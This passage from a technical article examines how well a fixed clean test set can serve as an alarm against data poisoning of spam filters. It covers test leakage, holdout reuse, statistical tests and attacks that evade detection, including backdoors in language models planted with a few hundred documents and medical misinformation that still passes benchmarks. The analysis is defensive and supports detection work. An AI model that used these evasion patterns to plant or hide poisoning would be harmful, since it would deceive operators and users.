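An accuracy alarm should be much less fragile than most of these defences. They train or tune something on the trusted set, so one bad example can affect every later decision. One bad item in 100 can shift an accuracy score by at most one percentage point. Bad items have a larger effect on small subsets. For example, an operator might keep a separate score for 20 scam messages, as the 2006 proposal implies. If an attacker gets 10 of them labelled as wanted mail, a filter that lets all 20 through will score 50% on that subset instead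 of zero.

Careful labelling does not fully solve this. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with changed labels, though they still missed many. When the attacker altered the images but left the labels correct, people did little better than random selection. The watch spammer from the 2010 paper also sends correctly labelled poison, because his first messages are harmless and "wanted" is the right label for them. If staff include such messages in the test set, a filter that has learned to accept watch adverts scores higher. A provider cannot avoid this risk completely, because much of a spam test set has to be mail that attackers wrote.

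Zeng and colleagues propose an automated method, Meta-Sift, that tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned examples differ statistically from clean ones, so the worst split tends to separate them. They report that the method selected only clean examples under a wide range of attacks, in tests with four image datasets and twelve attack settings. An operator could use it to check a set drawn from untrusted mail, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attack designed to avoid it.

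### Test items in the training data

If test messages enter the training data with their labels, the filter can memorize them. Let λ be the share of the set that has leaked, and suppose the filter gets all of that share right. If its accuracy on the rest is a, then

clean accuracy = λ + (1 − λ) · a

Suppose a filter has 95% accuracy, and engineers retrain it on data that contain both an attacker's poison and half of the test set. The filter memorizes the leaked half, and its accuracy on other messages falls to 90%. Clean accuracy is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, so the alarm does not go off. If only 10% of the test set had leaked, clean accuracy would have fallen to 91%, a drop of four points instead of the full five. An attacker who obtained the test set could hide the damage by sending in correctly labelled copies of it along with the poison.

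Leaks are common even in curated data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined public collections of brain scans used to train and test tumour classifiers. In one collection, 460 of 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-twin in the training data. In another, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images. A control collection of chest X-rays had no duplicates by the same criterion.

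Removing copies may not be enough, because different items can share a source. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that tissue images in training and test data often came from the same institutions, even where developers appeared to have removed overlapping cases, and linked the overlap to inflated scores. Similarly, a spam campaign can send thousands of slightly different messages from one template. If some are in the test set and others in the training window, the filter has trained on near-copies of test messages.

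Language models have a worse version of the problem, because their developers collect text from across the internet, including published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from the programming test HumanEval, and the model solved it and then produced the test's next problems in order. Counting only complete matches that included the answer, the paper found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that running a test through an API also risks exposing the questions, since each run sends them to another company's computers.

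*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. A recent message can still repeat an old one. The paper also notes that searching for matching words misses overlaps in meaning. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) observes that repeated use of a test makes contamination more likely and harder to detect. Outsiders often have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour, but a mail provider owns its training data, so it can search every training window for exact and near copies of the test messages before it retrains.

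### Choosing releases with the same set

A test set can influence a filter without being in the training data. Suppose a candidate fails the test, so the engineers change a setting and try again, and the fifth attempt passes. It may be a better filter, or it may have done well on these 10,000 messages by luck. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, explains that the usual statistical guarantees assume a model chosen independently of the test data. It says that the test set would ideally stay locked in a vault until the end of the analysis, but that modern practice is nothing like this.

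Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set.

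Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely, but can only ask the program about the holdout. For a question such as "how accurate is this filter?", it works as follows:

1. It computes the filter's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set, without showing the second figure to the analyst.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold T, to which it adds a little random noise.
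3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The answers reveal so little about individual holdout examples that the analyst cannot easily fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that uncover overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

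Thresholdout does not fit the alarm well without changes. With the experiment's threshold of T = 0.04, a filter with 98% accuracy on its training data and 95.4% on the fixed set would usually get the answer "98%", because the gap is smaller than T. That answer would hide the fall in the original spam example. Drift also makes recent training mail differ from the old test mail, so the two accuracies could differ even without overfitting and use up the budget quickly. But the proof allows any estimate in place of the training accuracy. An operator could use the previous release's clean accuracy, with a smaller T and a large enough set, and Thresholdout would then report a new figure only when the score had changed.

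Renggli and colleagues limit reuse by counting releases. If developers see only "pass" or "fail" each time, H releases can produce at most 2ᴴ different histories, and the set must be large enough to be reliable for all of them. To keep the error in each accuracy within ε, with probability 1 − δ, their basic method needs

n = (ln(1/δ) + H · ln 2) / 2ε²

Testing 32 releases with an error of one point and 99.99% reliability requires about 157,000 labels, compared with 46,000 for testing one model once. About 63,000 are enough for the 32 releases if someone else receives the results and the developers never see them. The paper also gives methods that reduce these numbers by up to a factor of 100 for some common test conditions. After the planned number of releases, the system signals that a new test set is needed, and developers can use the old one for tuning.

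### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Studies of heavily reused test sets have found less damage than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and scored models from about a decade of research on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet, whereas if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The order of the models hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

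They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Testing for it would require new data from exactly the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study that had such data, from about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem, the harm that can come from choosing a model's settings by its score on validation data. About 60% of the runs showed no such harm, and the rest showed some.

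Reusing a test set may inflate accuracy more for a spam filter than for ImageNet models, because a spam filter has only two classes. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain that an analyst who sees the accuracy of k models on n test items can, in the worst case, inflate the score on a two-class problem by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For 25 releases and 10,000 messages, √(k/n) is 0.05, or about five percentage points if the constant of proportionality is one. The possible inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows, which may help explain why ImageNet has lasted so well.

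The worst case of test set reuse requires someone to exploit the scores deliberately. For engineers who retrain and test once a quarter, out-of-date labels and leaked messages are probably larger problems than reuse. Reuse becomes a more serious concern if they respond to each alarm by adjusting the filter until it passes.

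## How large a drop must be to count

Suppose a smaller provider's fixed clean set holds 2,000 messages. The current filter classifies 1,900 of them correctly (95%), and the retrained candidate classifies 1,880 correctly (94%). The candidate makes 20 more errors, so it is worse on these messages. The engineers need statistics to conclude anything beyond that, such as that the candidate would also do worse on other mail of the same kind, or that the new training data caused the drop. The 2,000 messages may happen to suit the old filter, and training usually involves random choices that may have turned out badly this time.

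### The error in a single score

If a filter has accuracy p on all mail of the kind that staff sampled, its score on n randomly chosen messages varies from one sample to the next. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000) = 0.0049

or 0.49 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give this filter a score between 94% and 96%. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the formula against repeated experiments on three classification tasks and found that it matched the observed variation reasonably well.

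If the engineers had scored the two filters on separate samples, both scores would contain this error, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.49 × √2 = 0.69 points. The 1-point fall would then have z = 1/0.69 = 1.45. Two equally good filters would show a fall at least that large about 7% of the time. By convention, a fall counts if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires z above 1.64.

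### Comparing the versions message by message

But both versions classified the same 2,000 messages. A message that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so much of the chance variation from choosing the messages affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists the failure to account for this among the faults of the two-sample calculation.

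The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard remedy in 1947. His test ignores the messages that both versions get right or both get wrong, and uses only the losses and gains. If the two versions are equally accurate on the wider population of mail, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test computes

z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

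| Losses | Gains | Fall in accuracy | z | Chance of so many losses if the versions are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1 point | 3.16 | 0.1% |
| 110 | 90 | 1 point | 1.41 | 9% |

The same one-point fall is strong evidence if the new filter misclassifies 30 messages the old one got right and correctly classifies 10 the old one got wrong, but weak evidence if those counts are 110 and 90. Two filters with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 208 messages, so with 200 disagreements pairing helps very little, and z is close to the 1.45 for separate samples. The paired test is most useful when the versions mostly make the same mistakes, as successive releases tend to do. It requires the operator to store every version's answer to every message.

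Much smaller falls can count too. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example with 10,000 items in which one model scores 99.7% and the other 99.6%. If the items that only one model gets right split 11 to 1, chance would produce that split about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a split of 25 to 15. In the original spam example, the new filter classified 270 fewer of the 10,000 clean messages correctly. The old filter had made only 190 errors, so there were at most 190 gains and 460 losses. That makes z at least 10.6, so the choice of messages can't explain the fall.

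Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a version of McNemar's test to compressed language models, using up to 25,282 benchmark questions. One compressed variant of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.79 points, and chance would produce a fall that large about once in 59,000 tries. They also report detecting a fall of 0.3 points in a larger model, but that result is less secure because they flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%, and only two did for this model. They calculate that such a rule can raise false alarms in up to 15% of cases, although it usually raised fewer in their simulations.

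Their results also show why an operator should not treat disagreements alone as damage. When they reran the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model, its score changed on 1.3% of the questions. One compressed variant disagreed with the original on 8.7% of them but scored slightly higher overall.

A fall that does not pass the threshold may still be real. Suppose the candidate's accuracy on the wider population is one point lower. With 2,000 messages, McNemar's test detects this about 94% of the time if the versions disagree on 2% of the mail, but only about 41% of the time if they disagree on 10%. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test on 500 items detects a true two-point difference only a quarter of the time. The differences that do pass overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, because at that sample size only a chance overestimate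 is large enough to pass.

### Bad data or an unlucky training run

McNemar's test can show that the candidate is worse on mail like that in the test set, but not that the new data made it worse. Training a neural network usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different filters if they use different seeds, the numbers that control these choices. Dietterich warns that a single comparison does not measure this variation, or variation from which training examples happened to be available. He still recommends McNemar's test when repeating the training is impractical, because it was the only one of the five tests he compared that had an acceptable rate of false alarms in that situation.

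The random seed alone can change a score noticeably. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 different seeds, and scores around 90.5% were as common as scores around 91%. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023). The average score was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

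Jordan then split the test images into two halves to check whether the runs that scored higher had produced better models. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other. Nearly all the variation between runs was luck on the particular test images, and he estimated that accuracy on the wider population of images had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points across runs.

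For two-class problems, Jordan derived a simple approximation:

variance of the score between runs ≈ error rate / 2n

With a 5% error rate and 2,000 test messages, the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs is √(0.05/(2 × 2,000)), or 0.35 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so retraining on unchanged data would lower the score by a full point or more about 2% of the time. The formula closely matched results on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10.

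In such cases, McNemar's test already accounts for variation between seeds, because random changes between runs produce about as many losses as gains. It doesn't account for that variation when some runs produce models that really are worse. Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on one task 1,000 times and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, almost all of it from real differences in quality. One of the worse runs could fail McNemar's test even if the training data were clean, and engineers who searched the data for poison would find nothing.

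The networks also varied more in quality when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy on the wider population was 0.034 points for photographs and 0.257 for sketches. A fixed set of old mail becomes less like the recent training mail every year, so scores on it may vary more between runs as it ages, though Jordan did not test such gradual change.

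Some measures vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer. That rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. An operator who tracks such a measure on the fixed set needs a separate threshold for it.

An operator can estimate the variation for a particular filter directly:

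1. Take the training data of a trusted release and train the filter on them ten times, changing only the seed.
2. Score all ten filters on the fixed clean set, and compute the mean and the standard deviation s.
3. Compare the new candidate with that mean. If only the seed mattered, the gap would have a standard deviation of s × √(1 + 1/10).

If s is 0.35 points, a candidate one point below the mean is 2.7 standard deviations below it. Chance would produce such a gap about 1% of the time, allowing for the rough estimate of s that ten runs give. If training takes little compute, the engineers can also train ten filters on the new data and compare the two averages. The standard error of that difference is 0.16 points, so random variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain a one-point fall.

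This procedure doesn't account for chance variation in which messages arrived during the training window. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for each. Resampling the data caused the most variation, and the starting parameters generally caused less than half as much variance. Their resampling changed the test items as well as the training items, so the result probably overstates the effect on a fixed test set. An operator can measure that effect by drawing each training set at random, with replacement, from the trusted data while keeping the test set the same.

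Not every filter needs these extra runs. When Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear model, its score had a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

### Testing every week

Suppose the provider retrains every week and tests each release at the 5% level. If nothing is ever wrong and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the engineers should expect two or three. Tests on the same messages are not independent, and reusing the set risks overfitting to it, but repeated testing still makes false alarms likely.

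The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then needs z above about 3.1 to raise an alarm, and the chance of any false alarm during the year stays below 5% even if the tests are not independent. But a true one-point fall that the ordinary test would detect 94% of the time now has only about a 52% chance of detection in any one week.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, developed less conservative corrections that account for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, these methods still controlled how often unacceptable updates were approved, and they approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did.

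Weekly tests can also miss a small fall that persists. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, adds up small shortfalls until they amount to an alarm. It works as follows on the 2,000-message set:

1. Use repeated training runs to set a baseline, here 1,900 correct answers, and a standard deviation, here 7 messages (0.35 points).
2. For each release t, compute the shortfall zₜ = (1,900 − correct answers) / 7.
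3. Subtract an allowance k from the shortfall, add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it is negative: Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).
4. Raise an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h.

In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to detect, and gives 0.5 as a common default. The operator then chooses h from the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before an alarm (SAS). With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a standard approximation gives about 340 releases between false alarms, or six and a half years of weekly releases. A lasting fall of one standard deviation takes about eight releases on average to detect. Separate weekly tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm every 20 weeks on average.

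| Release | Correct answers | Shortfall z | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,904 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,890 | 1.43 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1,893 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1,889 | 1.57 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1,892 | 1.14 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 1,889 | 1.57 | 4.21 (alarm) |

None of these releases is far enough below the baseline to raise an alarm by itself, but the sixth brings the sum above 4. After an alarm, the operator investigates and restarts the sum. JMP, another maker of statistics software, describes a variant that restarts the sum above zero, so a second alarm comes sooner if the repair failed.

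A CUSUM also adds up harmless drops in accuracy, such as those caused by labels going out of date, and will eventually pass the limit unless staff correct the labels or reset the baseline. Even if nothing changes, it will eventually raise a false alarm.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that control the false alarm rate however often the operator checks. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses "testing by betting", in which an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the model's error rate has passed an acceptable level. If the error rate has not passed that level, the odds do not favour the gambler, whose chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most one in 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false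 alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also limits false alarms and tries to detect harmful shifts sooner. These methods need a deployed model's errors on incoming data, because a frozen filter's score on the fixed set never changes.

### How many messages the set needs

The sizes that Renggli and colleagues derived for estimating the accuracy of each version are already large, and an alarm needs the difference between two versions. Their basic method estimates the two accuracies separately, each to within half the permitted error, which roughly quadruples the number of labels. For 32 releases and 99.99% reliability, it requires:

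| Permitted error in the difference | Developers never see the results | Developers see each pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 2.5 points | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

By this standard, a set of 10,000 messages can measure the change only to within about eight points if developers see the results, or five if they don't.

These figures assume the worst case, in which successive versions could differ on any number of messages. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of messages, Renggli and colleagues need only 29,000 labels for a one-point error when the results stay hidden from developers, or 67,000 when developers see them. Staff can also label just the messages on which the versions disagree, which takes about 2,188 labels per release, or three hours' work at five seconds per label. Renggli and colleagues tested their system on eight successive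 versions of a program that classified emotions in text. For a two-point error at 99.8% reliability, the basic method would have needed 44,268 labelled items, but the improved method needed no more than the 5,509 available.

An operator who accepts more risk can use a smaller set. If the versions disagree on 10% of messages, about 6,200 labeled messages give McNemar's test an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point drop in accuracy in a single release, with a 5% false alarm rate.

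Kübler and colleagues also suggest shortening the test by dropping items whose results rarely change. They ran one model ten times with added randomness on 12,032 questions, and the results for 5,604 of them never changed. Leaving those questions out preserved 86% to 89% of the disagreements in tests of two compressed variants. This is riskier for detecting poisoning, because an attacker may change the filter's answers on messages that random variation never affects.

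### How many alarms are real

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose an attacker compromises 1% of retrainings, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those and in 5% of the uncompromised ones. Out of 10,000 retrainings, 100 are compromised and cause 80 alarms. The other 9,900 cause 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or about 14%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. The same is true of the spam filter's alarm. If it caught every compromised retraining, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it still caught 80% but went off in only 0.5% of honest retrainings, the share would rise to 62%.

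A stricter threshold cannot achieve that alone, because it also misses more attacks. If a test catches 80% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, tightening that rate to 0.5% means it catches only about 47%, though nearly half of the alarms would then be real. A larger test set would help, and so would retraining the suspect candidate with a new seed before anyone investigates. If the two results were independent, requiring an alarm from both would make 72% of alarms real and still catch 64% of attacks. Retraining helps with false alarms caused by the seed, but not with those caused by out-of-date labels, which would lower the score both times.

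## Which poisoning attacks lower clean accuracy

The last calculation assumed that the alarm goes off in 80% of compromised retrainings. The actual rate depends on what the attacker wants. To ruin a spam filter for everybody, he has to make it misclassify ordinary mail, which lowers accuracy on the fixed clean set because that set is a sample of ordinary mail. An attacker who only wants his own scam delivered gains nothing from other errors, and they may expose him. The alarm can work well against an attempt to ruin the filter, but when the attacker only wants his scam delivered, it may go off hardly more often than it does by chance.

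### Attacks that spoil the whole model

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies availability poisoning of a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. He collects his own set of correctly labelled examples and searches for the poisoned training item that most increases the classifier's loss on them. This loss also counts near misses, but it closely follows the error rate. The attacker is therefore trying to lower almost the same accuracy that the operator monitors, and the damage will also appear on the operator's fixed test set if that set contains the same kind of data.

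The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs that the paper shows, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A fixed test set of a few hundred images would reveal that increase. But one image was 1% of the training data, and results varied a lot between repeated runs. The attacker also chose the label of his image. Biggio and colleagues point out that a spammer can't count on choosing the labels, because the filter's users label the mail.

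The clean accuracy of neural networks is harder to lower. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, retrained from scratch, and compared their attack with adding mislabeled images. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a stronger attack with the same amount of poison. Both papers used MNIST's handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and the other three models are neural networks.

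| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Fall, wrong labels | Fall, 2022 attack | Fall, 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 points | 2.79 points | 22.97 points |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

Both test sets hold 10,000 images, so an operator could detect every fall in accuracy in the last two columns. The smallest fall, 1.11 points, is 111 extra errors. The clean network made 87 errors, so the poisoned network corrected at most 87 and made at most 198 new ones, and McNemar's test gives z of at least 6.5.

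Wrong labels barely affected the neural networks. The 0.16-point fall on CIFAR-10 is about equal to the standard deviation in accuracy that Jordan measured across unpoisoned training runs of a similar network. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, accuracy on MNIST fell by only 0.1 points for one network and 0.07 for the other. An alarm would miss such an attack, but the attack would do almost no harm on average. It would do more harm if the attacker mislabelled only one kind of input, as the shops' rival does with newsletters.

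### How much poison a visible fall takes

The 2023 attack visibly lowered accuracy with less than 3% poison. With 0.8%, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 2.77 points and logistic regression lost 8.25. More poison did more damage, but with diminishing returns. The convolutional network lost 20.10 points at 10% poison and 23.80 with equal numbers of poisoned and clean images.

For a filter that retrains on a million messages, 0.8% is 8,000, which a spammer can easily send. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that most such attacks, including their own, assume the attacker also knows a lot about the model and its clean training data. Some of their poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range. When the researchers clipped these values, the 3% attack on the convolutional network lowered accuracy by 5.87 points instead of 9.55. A defence that removes outliers from the training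 data reduced the fall further, to 4.36 points, which is still easy to detect.

The 2023 paper also asks whether there is an amount of poison below which an attack must fail. Training settles where the pulls of the training examples on the model's parameters cancel out. If an attacker wants training to settle at particular bad parameters, the poison has to balance the clean data there:

(1 − λ) · g(clean) + λ · g(poison) = 0

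Here λ is the share of poison in the combined data, and each g is an average gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the examples pull the model's parameters. For common classifiers, there is a limit to how strongly one example can pull against the clean data, so below a certain λ no choice of poison satisfies the equation.

Poisoning can lower accuracy even when there is too little poison to reach the attacker's target parameters, so operators cannot treat smaller amounts as safe. For the convolutional network, the researchers chose target parameters that lowered accuracy by 24.78 points and calculated that reaching them takes at least 0.98 poisoned images for every clean one. With 3% poison, training could not reach those parameters, but it still produced a model 9.55 points less accurate than the clean one.

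More clean data does help limit the damage from poisoning. In the 2022 paper, two older attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though poison stayed at 3% of its size. One of them had worked well in earlier research on 1,000 training images, but it lowered the accuracy of neural networks trained on the full MNIST set by less than half a point. An operator who reads that a small share of poison ruined a model should check how much training data the researchers used.

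### How far accuracy checks cover availability attacks

These results mostly support the view of Vassilev and colleagues that standard metrics usually reveal availability poisoning because it degrades performance substantially. The large degradation is partly a matter of definition, since an attack that leaves ordinary performance intact has failed as availability poisoning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) similarly notes that most attacks on overall accuracy would fail validation by a customer who has someone else train the model.

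The same paper mentions attacks that a clean accuracy check would miss because they leave accuracy unchanged. Some make a model less fair, and others make it slower or increase its energy use. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies energy and latency attacks as availability violations, so clean accuracy does not detect all availability attacks. An operator can partly close this gap by recording how long each version takes to classify the fixed set.

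If the alarm reliably detects a one-point drop in accuracy, an attacker might also aim for half a point and repeat the attack at later retrainings. The alarm then limits how much harm he can do at once, provided the engineers compare each release with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor.

### Testing each message before it enters training

A provider can also use trusted mail to check each training message before it reaches the filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) calls this Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The method compares filters trained with and without the message being tested, and it also produced the 2010 SpamBayes results. In the 2008 experiments, each comparison used 20 trusted messages for training and 50 for validation, and the researchers averaged the damage over five random draws. They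 tested the method on spam padded with dictionary words. Adding one attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more wanted messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misclassify at most 4.4 more. Any threshold between those figures separates the two groups perfectly.

The training set has to be small because a single message can measurably change the behaviour of a filter trained on 20 messages, but usually not one trained on a million. Using small sets also requires a lot of computation at scale, since checking a million messages with five draws each takes about five million short training runs. Vassilev and colleagues note that later methods need less computation.

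RONI did much worse in 2010 against an attack on one future email, because the validation set does not contain the email that the poison affects. RONI could also miss messages that are harmful only in combination, since it tests them one at a time.

Concept drift can also cause RONI to reject correct data. When users start to regard newsletters as spam, the first correct reports contradict the older labels in the validation set. RONI may then reject those reports as harmful and delay the filter's adaptation.

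### Attacks on one input or one group

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs!* that a successful attack on one input can barely change overall accuracy. They retrained only the last layer of an existing image network to tell dogs from fish. For each of 1,099 test images in turn, they added one poisoned training image designed to make the network misclassify that test image, and it worked every time. Test accuracy, about 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 points on average and by 0.4 at most. A fall of 0.2 points is about two images, one of which may be the target.

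Retraining only the last layer made the attack unusually easy. When the researchers trained a whole network, they needed dozens of poisoned images for each target and succeeded less often. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, criticize the usual practice of averaging success rates over randomly chosen targets, because some targets are much easier to poison than others. They found that measurements on a clean model can predict which targets are easy.

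A subpopulation attack, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), targets a whole group of inputs, such as those that share certain attributes or that the model represents similarly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs only minimal knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned items proportional to the size of the group. The attack also harms the model's performance on members of the group that were never in the training data.

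As with the newsletters, the smaller the group, the less its errors change the overall score. Suppose a provider's filter has 95% accuracy on mail from one bank, which makes up 0.5% of the fixed test set, and poisoning reduces that accuracy to zero. Clean accuracy falls by only 0.005 × 0.95, or 0.475 percentage points, even though the bank's customers get none of its messages.

Whether McNemar's test detects this depends on how often the two versions classify other mail differently. The table assumes these differences split evenly between gains and losses.

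| Size of fixed set | Messages from the bank | z if versions disagree on 2% of other mail | z if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With the usual threshold of 1.64, only the larger set raises an alarm, and only if the new version otherwise behaves much like the old one. If the provider tests weekly with the stricter threshold of about 3.1, none of the four cases raises an alarm.

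These attacks are also hard for other defences to stop. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and report that Jagielski and colleagues proved an impossibility result for subpopulation attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend protecting the training data, for example with access controls and records of where each item came from.

### Backdoors

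A backdoor barely changes clean accuracy because the fixed test set normally doesn't contain the trigger. In the 2017 patch experiment, published by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg as *BadNets*, the backdoored network assigned more than 99% of handwritten digits with the trigger to the class the researchers had chosen. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher (17 extra errors per 10,000 images) than that of a network trained on clean data, and sometimes it was lower.

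Attackers have since used less obvious triggers. Vassilev and colleagues describe face recognition systems with backdoors that respond to sunglasses or earrings, and backdoors that survive retraining of the last few layers on clean data. An everyday trigger is riskier for the attacker, because some people in an ordinary test set wear sunglasses. If 1% of the test images contain the trigger and the model gets them all wrong, clean accuracy falls by almost a percentage point, so an attacker who wants to avoid the alarm will prefer a rare trigger.

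Poisoning can also teach a language model false statements without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. A hospital that used those benchmarks as its fixed clean test set would not have detected the poisoning.

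The amount of poison a backdoor needs may hardly depend on the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

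By contrast, the share of poison mattered a great deal in the availability attacks that Lu and co-workers studied. This is probably because poison meant to spoil ordinary answers has to counteract the clean data that teach those answers. Clean data contain almost no examples of a rare trigger phrase, so they do little to counteract a few hundred poisoned documents that use one. If that is right, collecting more clean data protects a model against the attacks that the alarm can detect, but not against those it misses.

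### An attack that delays the fall

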